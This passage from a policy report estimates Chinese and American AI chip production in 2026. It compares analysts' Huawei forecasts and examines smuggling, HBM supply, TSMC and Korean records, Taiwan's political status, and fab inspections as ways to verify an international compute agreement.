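| SemiAnalysis, Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 chips | 200,000–240,000 |
| Institute for Progress, cited by Hudson Institute | 2026 | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | 140,000–360,000 |
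| McGuire, main and generous scenarios | 2026 | 1 million and 2 million chips | 650,000 and 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 240,000 chips | 120,000 |
| Epoch AI, Huawei with all memory | 2026 | 1.5 million chips | 880,000 |

Estimates of Huawei's 2026 output range from 120,000 to 880,000 H100-equivalents, excluding McGuire's scenarios, which are assumptions rather than measurements. Both figures come from Epoch AI, so much of the spread depends on which chips an analyst counts. Of the 880,000, about 380,000 come from chips with slower memory, another 380,000 from chips with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and only 120,000 from chips with Chinese HBM. The Institute for Progress based its estimate on China's capacity to make both dies and HBM, so its range is closer to 120,000 than to 880,000.

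But even analysts who count the same thing can reach very different totals, depending on their assumptions. Epoch AI treats CXMT's 30,000 wafers a month as the rate reached at the end of 2026, not the average for the year, and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Both assumptions seem reasonable, but a verifier who made neither would have expected nearly a million chips with Chinese HBM instead of Epoch's 240,000.

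Stockpiles cause a similar problem, since an analyst has to subtract one uncertain number from another. Chinese firms acquired about 13 million HBM stacks before US controls took full effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of them, or 10.4 million, and that it had used about 7.6 million by the end of 2025. After packaging losses, the other 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. That figure would fall to 150,000 if Huawei's share was 70 per cent and rise to 410,000 if it was 90 per cent.

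Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips because it thinks Huawei used smuggled HBM in 2025 and saved part of the stockpile. It infers the smuggling from unusual revenue jumps at two Samsung distributors and calls the result highly speculative.

### A marginal producer, or an underestimated one?

McGuire argues that China is a marginal producer of AI chips and becoming more so. Even in his generous scenario, Huawei's computing output falls from about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia is improving its chips faster. Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion with more detailed evidence. It estimates Huawei's output at below 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026, and at no more than 6 per cent even at the extremes of its confidence intervals. These comparisons may overstate how well Huawei's chips perform in practice. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that a 910C performs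 about 60 per cent as well as an H100, and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

SemiAnalysis agrees that memory is scarce but thinks outsiders underestimate the rest of China's chip supply chain. It expected that SMIC could make several million Ascend dies a year with small improvements in yield, and noted that Chinese companies had stockpiled years' worth of chipmaking tools before export controls took effect. On this view, output is low because of the memory shortage alone, which China may be able to fix or work around.

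IDC's shipment data gives some support to the second view. Huawei shipped more than 300,000 AI chips in the first half of 2025, already more than the Commerce Department's figure for the whole country for the whole year. Its 572,000 chips in the first half of 2026 would be worth at least 290,000 H100-equivalents even if all of them were 950s, which is near the top of the Institute for Progress range for the entire year. The two figures are not fully comparable, because some of those chips contained foreign dies or memory that the institute left out. But if Huawei kept up that pace, a verifier who used that range as a limit on its output would be wrong before the end of the year.

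SemiAnalysis made a related mistake when it forecast that Huawei could not make even a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei's 950PR, which was in mass production by early 2026, is designed for prefill, the stage when a model reads the user's input. Slow memory matters less at that stage. If Epoch AI has identified the chip's memory correctly, Huawei avoided much of the HBM shortage by using slower memory. This makes the 950PR weaker, but an agreement that counts chips or peak speed would still have to include it.

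Some higher estimates warrant caution. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that China's shipments of high-end AI chips will reach 5 million in 2026, up 83 per cent. IDC counted only about 2 million accelerators from all makers in the first half and expected growth of 19 per cent for the year. The two firms may define the market differently, but the Global Times article does not explain how.

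On balance, China looks like a marginal producer compared with Nvidia, but several outsiders have underestimated how many chips it could assemble. Those underestimates matter more for verification. According to McGuire, the largest AI data centre operating in December 2025 contained the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's 2026 production would fill three such sites, so an error of a third in that figure would be enough to fill one.

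### Which is harder to see, the fabs or the smugglers?

Smuggling is still the larger source of uncertainty about how many chips China already has. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, a range of about 1.3 million. For domestic production in 2025, the Commerce Department's and SemiAnalysis's estimates differ by about 420,000. SemiAnalysis also counted 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, together worth a little over 200,000 H100-equivalents. Even if all of that 2024 output were in doubt, the uncertainty about production across both years would be only about half the uncertainty about smuggling.

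The ranges for smuggling and for Huawei's 2026 output are proportionally similar. The top of the smuggling range is 5.5 times the bottom, and the ratio for Huawei's output is about seven. The comparison is rough because the smuggling range is one group's 90 per cent interval, while the production range is the spread between separate forecasters' estimates.

For new chips, however, production may add about as much uncertainty each year as smuggling does, or more, depending on how one treats imported parts. The smuggling range covers a little over three years of export controls, so it averages roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents a year. The lowest and highest estimates of 2026 production are 760,000 apart, though much of that gap concerns foreign memory. If one counts only chips made with Chinese HBM, the gap shrinks to 240,000.

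Imported parts also make it hard to separate the two problems. A Huawei chip with smuggled Korean memory counts as Chinese production, but the memory's manufacturer has a record of making that memory. A verifier with access to Samsung's accounts could probably narrow the production estimate without entering a Chinese fab. Such access will become less useful as memory from CXMT replaces foreign memory.

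Even when imported chips appear in the statistics, outsiders are unsure how much computing power they provide. IDC did not say which models made up Nvidia's 678,000 chips, or whether they included banned ones. The total would be about 110,000 H100-equivalents if all were H20s, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China, and 678,000 if all were H200s. Neither extreme is likely, but the difference between them is larger than the disagreement about Huawei's production in 2025. Nvidia's sales records could resolve most of this uncertainty.

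Trade statistics can also help outsiders estimate how many chips are smuggled into China, but not how many are made and kept there, because chips that never cross a border don't appear in import or export records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips.

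An outsider could try to avoid these problems by estimating China's total stock of chips from how much computing its companies do, as ChinaTalk has done. Adding the chips needed to serve users to a training cluster of about 128,000 H100-equivalents gives a minimum of 558,000. Assuming that only 20 per cent of the country's capacity is in use at any time raises the estimate to 2.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on supply, was almost the same.

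The agreement provides limited reassurance because the total depends directly on the 20 per cent figure, which comes partly from conversations with people in the industry. The estimate would be 1.4 million at 40 per cent and 5.6 million at 10 per cent. ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. The method would also miss demand from a secret cluster that served no public customers.

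### What would change the picture

A better supply of HBM would increase China's AI chip output the most in the near term. SemiAnalysis calculated that if Huawei had enough memory for all the dies that China's advanced fabs could make, it could produce more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 (about 4 million H100-equivalents) instead of 300,000. If the US relaxed its HBM controls, sellers would have records of legal memory imports, but chip output would start to depend on SMIC's yields, which are secret.

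Domestic HBM would lead to the same result more slowly, and without the sellers' records. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, it would make 12 to 18 million. A 25 per cent error on 15 million would be almost 4 million H100-equivalents, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the AI compute in China today.

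More fabs for processor dies would add little to China's output of AI chips while memory is scarce. But they would give a verifier more sites to monitor and make it easier for China to increase production quickly once it had more memory.

Legal imports, which Beijing has so far discouraged, would increase China's total computing power but make it easier to account for, because sellers would have a record of every imported chip. McGuire estimates that importing 3 million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than its annual domestic production could until 2028 or 2029. Huawei does not expect to match the H200 until it releases the Ascend 960 in 2027, and sources differ on whether the release is due in the first quarter or the fourth. The Institute for Progress doubts that H200 imports would slow China's own chipmaking, so outsiders would still be uncertain how much its fabs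 produce. The institute also assumes that some smuggling of newer Nvidia chips would continue.

Domestic lithography would matter most after 2030. It would let SMIC move beyond 5 nm and put more computing power on each wafer. It would also remove one of the few outside checks on China's capacity. Foreign toolmakers know roughly how many machines they have sold to Chinese fabs, though not what each one is making. If China built its own lithography machines, the records of how many existed would be held in China.

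## What the United States makes at home and what it needs from Taiwan and South Korea

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, but the United States cannot yet produce a complete one in volume. It has fabs that can make advanced processor dies, but only a little advanced packaging and almost no production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its chip designers rely on packaging plants in Taiwan. Each step done abroad leaves records abroad, so what a verifier can learn about American chips depends partly on what Taiwan and South Korea are willing to share.

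### Fabs on American soil

TSMC's Arizona site is the most important US site for AI. By July 2026 its first fab was increasing output of 4 nm-class chips and contributing to profits, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). Nvidia's Blackwell chips use this process generation, and TSMC was already making some of them in Arizona in October 2025, as the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) notes.

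The second fab, which will make 3 nm chips, is built but not yet producing. TSMC told investors in October 2026 that it was installing machines there and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). The company had planned for 2028 but brought the date forward because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. A third fab should receive its machines in September 2027 and start to contribute in 2028 at the earliest, and TSMC has begun preparing the ground for a fourth.

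TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) puts TSMC's total planned US spending at $265 billion, which could eventually give Arizona ten fabs and two packaging plants. The later ones have no timetable. TSMC is also assessing sites in Texas and discussing a role in Terafab, a fab that Elon Musk's companies plan to build, though TSMC insists on running any plant it takes part in.

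Intel owns the most advanced fabs of any American company. It has cut the cost of 18A, its newest process in production, by 40 per cent, but its manufacturing arm still lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had not finished its programmes for outside customers (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*). Among 18A products, Mynavi News (2026, *米Intel決算、21％増収も10〜12月期見通し届かず PC低迷で時間外株価は一時21％安*) singles out Wildcat Lake, a processor for personal computers, for strong demand.

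Intel's accounts suggest that it makes little for other companies. Intel (2026) reported $6.7 billion of quarterly manufacturing revenue and subtracted $6.3 billion for sales between its own divisions. If nearly all of those internal sales were chips, outside customers paid only about $0.4 billion. Intel's fast-growing data-centre business sells mainly ordinary server processors, and TSMC makes Intel's AI accelerator, Gaudi 3. Intel's next process, 14A, is still in development. Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* (2026) reports that the 14A design kit, the set of files customers need to design a chip for the process, has reached version 0.9.

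Intel adds little to the supply of AI chips today, but it is the nearest American equivalent to SMIC because it is a domestic company with domestic fabs and keeps its own records. If the US government wanted dies that no foreign company knew about, it would probably go to Intel before TSMC.

Samsung is the third company with an advanced fab project in the United States. It has a $16.5 billion contract, announced in July 2025, to make Tesla's AI6 chips at its plant in Taylor, Texas. Tesla wants the chips for cars and robots as well as data centres, so an agreement would need to define which of them count as AI chips.

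The companies do not normally publish wafer counts for individual sites, so the total number of AI dies these fabs produce is hard to estimate.

### Memory and packaging are the missing steps

Micron is the only American producer of HBM, but it makes the memory mainly in Taiwan and Japan. It is building a fab in Idaho for DRAM, the memory stacked to make HBM, and expects the first wafers in mid-2027. SK Hynix plans to package HBM in Indiana from 2028, using memory dies from South Korea. Neither project would give the United States a complete domestic supply of HBM before 2028.

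Packaging is a little further along. Intel has run an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico since 2024, and Amkor, an American packaging company, plans to open one in Arizona in 2028. TSMC was still applying for a permit for its first Arizona packaging plant in January 2026, so that plant is unlikely to have handled many chips this year.

Intel's packaging method, EMIB, competes with TSMC's CoWoS. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors in October that customers still preferred CoWoS. He has an interest in saying so, but the Institute for Progress also found that virtually all US AI chips used CoWoS. Designers cannot easily switch because they have to design each chip around its package.

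In principle, a company could already have Intel in New Mexico package a die from TSMC's Arizona fab into an AI chip, but the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would still come from abroad. Large-scale production of fully domestic chips looks unlikely before 2028, and even then Micron would need to make HBM in the United States.

### How much still comes from Taiwan

Taiwan probably packages more than 95 per cent of US AI chips, because nearly all of them use TSMC's CoWoS packaging and TSMC has no working packaging plant in the United States. The share would be lower if Intel had quietly won a large AI customer, but its $0.4 billion of outside revenue makes that unlikely.

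The share of processor dies is much less certain. In October 2025 the Institute for Progress said only that TSMC made the "vast majority" of US AI chips in Taiwan. TSMC's overall capacity is a poor guide to the exact share, because AI chips use few wafers. For that overall capacity, Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) projects that plants outside Taiwan will hold about 20 per cent by 2028, and that the United States will hold about 30 per cent of TSMC's capacity for 2 nm and below by 2030.

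When TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, it planned for 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of Blackwell's size, and each B300, Nvidia's leading Blackwell chip, uses two. The Institute for Progress puts Blackwell yields at 60 to 80 per cent. If the fab made nothing else, it could therefore supply dies for 4.3 to 5.8 million chips a year:

240,000 × 60 × 0.6 ÷ 2 = 4.3 million

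The institute forecasts that Nvidia will produce a total of 4.34 million B300-equivalents in 2026. A single fab could make all of Nvidia's dies or none of them, and an outside observer would see the same total capacity either way. TSMC shares the fab among several customers, including Apple, so the number of Nvidia dies it actually makes must be well below the maximum.

Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses a 3 nm process, and Arizona will not make 3 nm chips until late 2027. The American share of AI dies may therefore fall for a while before it rises. A reasonable guess is that Taiwan makes at least four-fifths of AI dies in 2026, though only TSMC and its customers know the actual share.

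The balance should shift toward US production later in the decade, but Taiwan is expanding too. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that TSMC plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six abroad. Taiwanese officials have said the company should keep its newest processes in Taiwan.

### Is the United States a maker or a buyer?

The United States imports most of the AI chips it uses, either loose or inside servers. Companies in Taiwan and South Korea hold records of the chips' parts, and a verifier with access to those records could compare them with the American declaration, as it would for a Gulf state.

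That might not satisfy Beijing, which cannot compel TSMC, SK Hynix or Nvidia to disclose what they deliver to American data centres. When Washington checks a third country's chips, it can ask Nvidia for its sales figures and require exporters to hold a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains that since 2020 American controls have also covered any foreign firm that uses American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. Another American rule makes companies like TSMC vet their customers more closely.

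Some of the records also belong to the company that keeps the chips. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, have TSMC make them, and generally rent them out through cloud services instead of selling them, so there is no sale to an independent customer. The Institute for Progress forecasts 6.89 million B300-equivalents for 2026, of which about 2.55 million are non-Nvidia chips. AMD sells its chips to other companies, but much of the rest never goes through an ordinary sale. For these chips, TSMC's delivery records would be the main independent check.

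The case for treating the United States as a maker therefore rests on who controls the evidence, and it is strong for now because Beijing would have to take the word of American companies and partners. But this seems easier to fix than the corresponding problem in China. If TSMC agreed to show its shipments to a trusted verifier, the United States could be certified much like any importer. SMIC could also offer its records, but it is a Chinese company under Beijing's authority, so a verifier would want to check them against what happens inside the fab.

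Beijing might still suspect TSMC of helping Washington, since Taiwan depends on the United States for its security. But hiding chips in TSMC's accounts would be difficult, because its figures for packaged chips would have to match memory deliveries from South Korea, the designers' own sales and audited revenue. Several companies in different countries would have to cooperate to falsify a large entry. Even if none of the companies is neutral, these cross-checks protect against false entries better than a single set of domestic books would.

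This advantage will shrink as production moves to Arizona, Texas and perhaps Ohio. A chip with a die from Arizona, memory from Idaho and packaging from New Mexico would never cross a border. TSMC would still be a foreign company with its own records of the die, but US law would cover the fab, the staff and any secret order. A chip made entirely by American companies would come from Intel and Micron, and the United States would then be asking China for the same trust it is reluctant to give in return.

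### What China can learn on its own

Even without cooperation, Beijing can learn more about American chips than Washington can learn about Chinese ones from equivalent sources. TSMC is listed in Taipei and New York and reports its revenue by process every quarter. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that 3 nm chips brought in 33 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the 5 nm generation, which includes 4 nm, brought in 28 per cent. Total revenue was $46.7 billion, so these shares were worth about $15.4 billion and $13.1 billion. However, the figures combine phone processors with AI chips and do not separate Arizona from Taiwan.

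TSMC also discloses its yields, at least when they are good. It reports a yield of 98 per cent or more for CoWoS packages up to 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once. An outsider who accepts this figure knows one term in the production formula to within about two percentage points. There is no comparable public figure for packages made at Chinese plants.

Nvidia sometimes gives more specific figures. According to a 2026 Institute for Progress report, the company had made about 250,000 new H200s for Chinese customers by early March, when it reportedly stopped to wait for Beijing's approval. A few months earlier, Nvidia said it expected $500 billion in orders for Blackwell and Rubin chips in 2025 and 2026. But expected orders don't show how many chips were delivered, and Nvidia does not publish each chip's location.

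China can also get information through regulation. The Congressional Research Service describes conditions that Chinese antitrust authorities have attached to semiconductor deals, including a requirement to report to the regulator every six months. These reports cover how a company treats Chinese customers, so they probably provide little information about chips in America.

Court cases are harder to use for this purpose. The Super Micro indictment gives dates, quantities and routes that would otherwise have stayed secret, and Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, calls the alleged scheme potentially the largest export-control case in US history. But prosecutors bring such cases when chips leave for China, and they have no such reason to expose chips that an American agency bought and kept. A Chinese analyst would therefore learn very little about undeclared American data centres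 from US indictments.

Toolmakers' records also help Washington more than Beijing. American and Chinese fabs buy from the same American, Dutch and Japanese companies. China sells few advanced machines to the United States, so Beijing has no suppliers of its own to ask about Intel. Feith recommends the Chip EQUIP Act, a bill that would reduce those sales further by stopping subsidised American fabs from using equipment from countries such as China.

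None of this covers secret government purchases. Listed companies publish sales totals, which can run to hundreds of billions of dollars, so a classified order could be large in absolute terms and still be a small enough share to go unnoticed.

### The 1 per cent comparison

The Institute for Progress forecast in October 2025 that the US would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. If both sides tolerated a 1 per cent error in their records, the US could conceal 68,900 B300-equivalents, which is more than the low estimate for Huawei's entire output that year.

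The figure of 6.89 million includes all AI chips designed in the United States, wherever they are manufactured, according to a note in the institute's report. Feith repeats the number to the Senate as "U.S. production" without that qualification. The institute also claims that the United States will make 70 times as much HBM as China in 2026. That estimate treats all non-Chinese output as American, even though most of it is Korean.

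The institute assumes that American buyers get 75 per cent of these chips, or 5.17 million B300-equivalents, and that US partners get the rest. One per cent of the American share is 51,700, a little below the low estimate for Huawei. Each percentage point of error in the 75 per cent assumption would change the American total by 68,900.

The low end of Huawei's range, 62,000 B300-equivalents, comes from SemiAnalysis, and the high end, 160,000, comes from Bloomberg. The institute converts chips by total processing performance, the measure in US export rules, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. On this measure a B300 is worth 3.8 H100s, so Huawei's range is about 235,000 to 606,000 H100-equivalents. This is wider than the 140,000 to 360,000 in the previous section's table, which used an 8-bit conversion and was too low. Huawei's first-half shipments,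 worth at least 290,000 H100-equivalents, had therefore already passed the bottom of the range but were not close to the top.

In the table, the last row converts Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents in the same way.

| Estimate of Huawei's 2026 output | B300-equivalents | 1% of all US-designed chips, as a share of it | 1% of chips for US buyers, as a share of it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
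| SemiAnalysis | 62,000 | 111% | 83% |
| Bloomberg | 160,000 | 43% | 32% |
| Epoch AI, with all memory | 232,000 | 30% | 22% |

The result also depends on numerical precision. In its later report on Hopper chips, the Institute for Progress calculates that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would obtain 21 times as much new compute as China at 8-bit precision, and 49 times as much if companies could fully use Blackwell's 4-bit speed. Its earlier report used total processing performance and gave a ratio of 31. The lowest estimate of Huawei's output is 0.9 per cent of US output by total processing performance, but it would be roughly 1.3 per cent at 8 bits and 0.6 per cent at 4 bits. The claim that a 1 per cent error in the US figure exceeds Huawei's annual output is therefore true only for the lowest estimate, and only when measured by total processing performance or at 4 bits.

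With any of these choices, though, even a small percentage of American compute is large compared with China's total. An error of 68,900 B300-equivalents is about 260,000 H100-equivalents by the institute's measure, nearly enough to equip the largest AI data centre operating at the end of 2025.

An outsider also could not hope to get anywhere near one per cent accuracy. The institute reached 6.89 million by starting from projected Nvidia revenue, assuming that the total stock of Nvidia chips would grow 2.3-fold during 2026, and subtracting the old stock to get 4.34 million new B300-equivalents. It then divided by 63 per cent, Nvidia's share of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, to include other designers' chips. If Nvidia's share were 64 per cent instead, the total would fall by about 108,000. If the stock grew 2.4-fold, the total would rise by 530,000, which is more than three times Bloomberg's figure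 for Huawei.

That 530,000 is about 2 million H100-equivalents, and it comes from changing the first decimal place of one assumption. The lowest and highest estimates of Huawei's 2026 output in the previous section were about 760,000 apart. Outsiders know much less about Chinese production in proportion to what each country has, but in absolute terms, a Chinese analyst with only public sources may be more uncertain about American chips than an American analyst is about Huawei's.

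Beijing would need the records of TSMC, the memory makers and the chip designers to count chips to within about 1 per cent. That accuracy seems achievable for chips leaving the factory if Beijing has invoices and packaging counts. Tracing the chips to their final owners is harder, as the smuggling cases show.

### Taiwan as a witness

TSMC's packaging plants are probably the best single place to count American AI chips. Nearly all of the chips pass through these plants, each package already contains its processor dies and memory, and TSMC knows which designer ordered it. A daily count there would largely remove the need to know wafer numbers or die yields. It would also include chips that Google and Amazon order for themselves.

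Counting chips at TSMC would also help Washington. The company made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that reached Huawei through intermediaries, so its production records listed the wrong customer, although the die count was correct. Taiwan tightened its rules in June 2025 by adding Huawei and SMIC to the list of entities that exporters need a permit to supply. But Feith warned a year later that a gap in US rules might still let Chinese firms order advanced chips from TSMC and Samsung. If he was right, part of China's supply was also being made in Taiwan, and an agreement would need TSMC's production records to count it.

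Taiwan has reasons to take part. It would become hard to replace in an arrangement that both great powers cared about, which could make each more reluctant to endanger the island. It would also rather help design the rules than have Washington and Beijing negotiate about TSMC without it. Few places would benefit more if an agreement lowered the risk of war between the United States and China.

It also has reasons to resist. TSMC's customers, many of whom compete with each other, trust it with their designs and order volumes. Showing such data to an inspectorate with Chinese members could reveal which American company was about to expand. An agreement to limit compute might also reduce TSMC's revenue, which the company expects to grow by about 44 per cent in dollar terms in 2026. Taiwanese leaders would probably also worry that once TSMC's records were part of a US–China deal, the two governments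 might start bargaining over other Taiwanese interests.

Beijing has a more basic objection, because it regards Taiwan as part of China and opposes agreements that treat the island as a state. It would not accept Taiwan as a signatory alongside itself and the United States, and Washington does not formally recognise Taiwan as a state either. If a treaty counted chips by national territory and Beijing insisted on its own definition of China, TSMC's output in Taiwan would count toward China's total. To avoid this, the treaty would have to assign chips by the location of the data centre or the nationality of the owner, rather than by where they were made.

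### The nuclear precedent in Taiwan

Nuclear inspectors have worked in Taiwan for more than half a century, although its political status remains unsettled. In 1971, the United States was supplying Taiwan with nuclear equipment and fuel on the condition that Taiwan use them peacefully. That December, the United States and the government in Taipei, which still calls itself the Republic of China, signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agreement made the IAEA responsible for checking that Taiwan met the US condition.

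The United Nations had given China's seat to Beijing that October, and the IAEA's board recognised Beijing three days after the signing. Taipei lost its place in the agency but continued to accept inspections. The IAEA now refers to the island as "Taiwan, China" and describes its relations with the authorities there as non-governmental. American supply agreements still require safeguards. Since Washington ended diplomatic relations with Taipei in 1979, nominally private institutes have handled their dealings. Beijing has tolerated this with good reason, since the inspections make a Taiwanese nuclear weapon less likely.

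Taiwan ran a covert nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s and 1980s while IAEA inspectors were visiting. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States, and Washington then pressed Taipei to close the research reactor at the centre of the programme. American intelligence and control over nuclear supplies seem to have mattered at least as much as the inspections in ending the programme.

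A chip agreement could copy some of this. Washington could make access to American chipmaking tools and design software conditional on a count at TSMC's plants, much as it once attached conditions to reactor fuel. A technical agency could do the counting under a contract with TSMC or a Taiwanese institute, so Taiwan would not have to sign the US–China treaty. The agency could call the island by whatever name Beijing would tolerate. The World Trade Organization is a second model. It admitted Taiwan in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a status close to what chip accounting would require.

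But nuclear inspectors in Taiwan are checking on Taiwan, while chip inspectors there would mostly be collecting evidence about the United States. The American government took part in the nuclear arrangement as an outside supplier that wanted the rules enforced, but in a similar chip arrangement it would be guaranteeing access to evidence about its own compliance. Beijing could fairly ask what would happen if the count showed missing chips and Washington told TSMC to stop cooperating.

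The timing also helped in 1971, because the IAEA signed its agreement just before its board recognised Beijing. Beijing only had to tolerate an existing agreement, whereas for chips it would have to approve a new one. A direct contract between TSMC and the inspecting agency, with reports sent to both capitals at the same time, would be better than a copy of the three-way agreement, because it would at least stop the United States from seeing the count first or withholding it.

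### South Korea between two customers

South Korea matters to verification mainly because of memory. In 2025, SK Hynix and Samsung together made roughly four-fifths of the world's HBM. Each B300 has eight stacks of HBM, so 6.89 million B300s would need about 55 million stacks. A verifier who knew how many stacks Korean companies and Micron had sent to each packaging plant could calculate an upper limit on US chip output and compare it with TSMC's count. The comparison would be inexact because other designers use different numbers of stacks, and some plan to use many more. TSMC's roadmap for 2028 includes a package that can hold up to 20 stacks.

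Huawei's earlier AI chips used Korean memory, and Epoch AI suspects that more was smuggled to Huawei after US controls took effect. Sales records from Samsung and SK Hynix could show how many memory stacks went missing and roughly how many Huawei chips they could support. The United States therefore has a strong interest in South Korea's participation, even though the same records would expose American production to China.

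Both Korean companies also have large memory fabs inside China. Samsung makes flash memory for storage in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. These fabs do not make finished HBM, but they need American equipment, which gives Washington leverage over the companies. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States removed both companies' Chinese plants from a programme that had let them import certain equipment without individual licences, effective at the end of 2025. Washington then gave them approvals for 2026 that must be renewed each year. It could use each renewal to ask for something in return, possibly including access to HBM records.

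China also has leverage over Korean chipmakers because it is a major market for their chips, hosts Korean-owned fabs, and can restrict a supplier's sales, as it did in May 2023 when it barred Micron's products from critical infrastructure. Korean firms would remember that ban if Washington asked them to hand over data about Chinese customers. American controls have also limited what Korean firms can sell. Since December 2024, US restrictions on HBM and DRAM have applied to Korean companies operating in China because their production relies on American technology.

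South Korea would probably prefer a verification scheme that imposed the same requirements on both sides. If Samsung and SK Hynix reported only their sales to Chinese buyers, Beijing would see South Korea as part of the American export-control system. Reporting every HBM sale to a joint agency would reduce secrecy equally for Chinese and American buyers, and the companies would not have to choose which government to disappoint.

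Unlike Taiwan, South Korea could sign a verification agreement itself, because the United States and China both recognise it. It also has long experience of international inspection at its nuclear plants. In December 2025 it was among the first to sign the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led statement on securing AI supply chains, but the declaration does not commit it to sharing sales data with China.

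### A bilateral deal without them

If Taiwan stayed out, Beijing would lose its best check on the United States. It could still examine customs data and designers' accounts and visit declared data centres, but the customs data and most of the accounts would come from the American side. South Korea's HBM sales might partly replace the lost check, since most of the memory for American chips goes to Taiwan for packaging. The sales figures would give Beijing an upper limit on production, but no record of which designer received the chips or where they went next.

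If South Korea stayed out and Taiwan took part, the count of American chips would barely change, because TSMC could report finished packages directly. The main loss would be to the United States, which without Korean sales records would find it harder to tell whether Huawei's output was limited by the supply of Chinese HBM or helped by foreign stacks. This loss would be worst in the next few years, while China still lacks memory, and would matter less once CXMT could supply Huawei alone.

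A deal without either would leave each side mainly with its own intelligence, public accounts and the other's declarations. This would suit the United States better in the short run, because its export licences and relations with suppliers already give it some of the data a treaty would provide. Beijing would have little reason to accept this as equal. It could still demand inspections at TSMC Arizona, Intel and American packaging plants. Those inspections would become more useful as production moved to the United States, but for 2026 they would miss nearly all the packages and most of the dies.

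## Whether inspections at fabs could close the gap

Inspections would give a verifier its own count of domestic production, the figure in the chip balance that a maker does not disclose. Four proposals describe how inspectors might do this, but they are not independent. Baker wrote the earliest, in 2023, and led the 2025 study. Aaron Scher co-wrote the other two, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The latter is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt work on AI smarter than humans.

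### Counting along the production line

The earliest possible check is a register of chip-making machines, since production begins with them. Baker would have each state declare its machines and their locations, and verifiers would compare the list with toolmakers' sales. Verifiers could use the number of lithography machines to calculate the maximum number of wafers a state can process. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one machine makes 150,000 exposures a month and each wafer needs 30 exposures on a machine of that type. The machine can then process at most 5,000 wafers a month, or 6,000 if the fab has found a way to use only 25 exposures per wafer. This maximum doesn't show how many wafers the fab actually processed, or whether they were used for AI chips or phone processors.

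The register's usefulness also depends on which machines it covers. The draft agreement suggests monitoring extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. TSMC, Samsung and Intel own these, so a register would give some indication of their capacity. But SMIC has to use older deep ultraviolet machines. A register that constrained China would have to include those, and many of them are in plants that have nothing to do with AI.

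Declarations of wafer starts (the number of blank wafers that enter production) narrow the wafer term further. They come from the state under inspection, but they are still of some use because, as Baker points out, detailed false reports are easier to disprove than vague ones. If Russia declared the number of long-range missiles at each base, one inspection could be enough to disprove the report, whereas a foreign government would need to know about many bases to disprove a single national total. A fab that declared its wafer starts by week and by product would give inspectors hundreds of figures to compare with its purchases of blank wafers and chemicals. But the declarations leave die yield unknown, and because a wafer takes months to become a chip, one year's starts do not match the same year's output.

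If verifiers had instruments on the production line, they would not have to rely on the declaration. Baker suggests putting counters on the machines or measuring the power they use. The IAEA monitors nuclear sites in a similar way, with more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, according to the draft agreement. Inspectors protect such equipment with seals, authenticate its data and test it against known samples. Baker judges that line instruments, combined with searches for undeclared machines, sample checks at data centres and a waiting period before old chips are scrapped, would give at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting each attempted violation.

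That figure is a judgement based on nuclear inspections rather than on a trial in a fab. Baker's cost estimate also assumes that instruments can measure output without interrupting production, and Baker warns that costs could otherwise be much higher. A counter also can't detect whether a die works. Fabs use electrical tests for that, and the draft agreement includes these tests among the steps to monitor. The results would show die yield directly, but they are among the information fabs least want outsiders to see.

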